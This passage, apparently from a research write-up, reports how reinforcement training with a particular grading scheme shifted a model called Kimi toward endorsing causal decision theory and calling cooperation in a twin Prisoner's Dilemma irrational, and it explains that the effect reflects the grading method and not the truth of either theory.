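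After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The model described cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But both before and after training, it always answered no when asked whether an online forum known for favouring cooperation recommended irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

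The change came from the way the researchers graded the answers, so it is not evidence that CDT is correct. If they had rewarded every answer with its group's average payoff and compared different groups, each cooperator would have raised that average by 1/16, and training would probably have favoured cooperation. They designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe with few resources, and they have no good estimate of how strong it would be in the ordinary training of commercial models.
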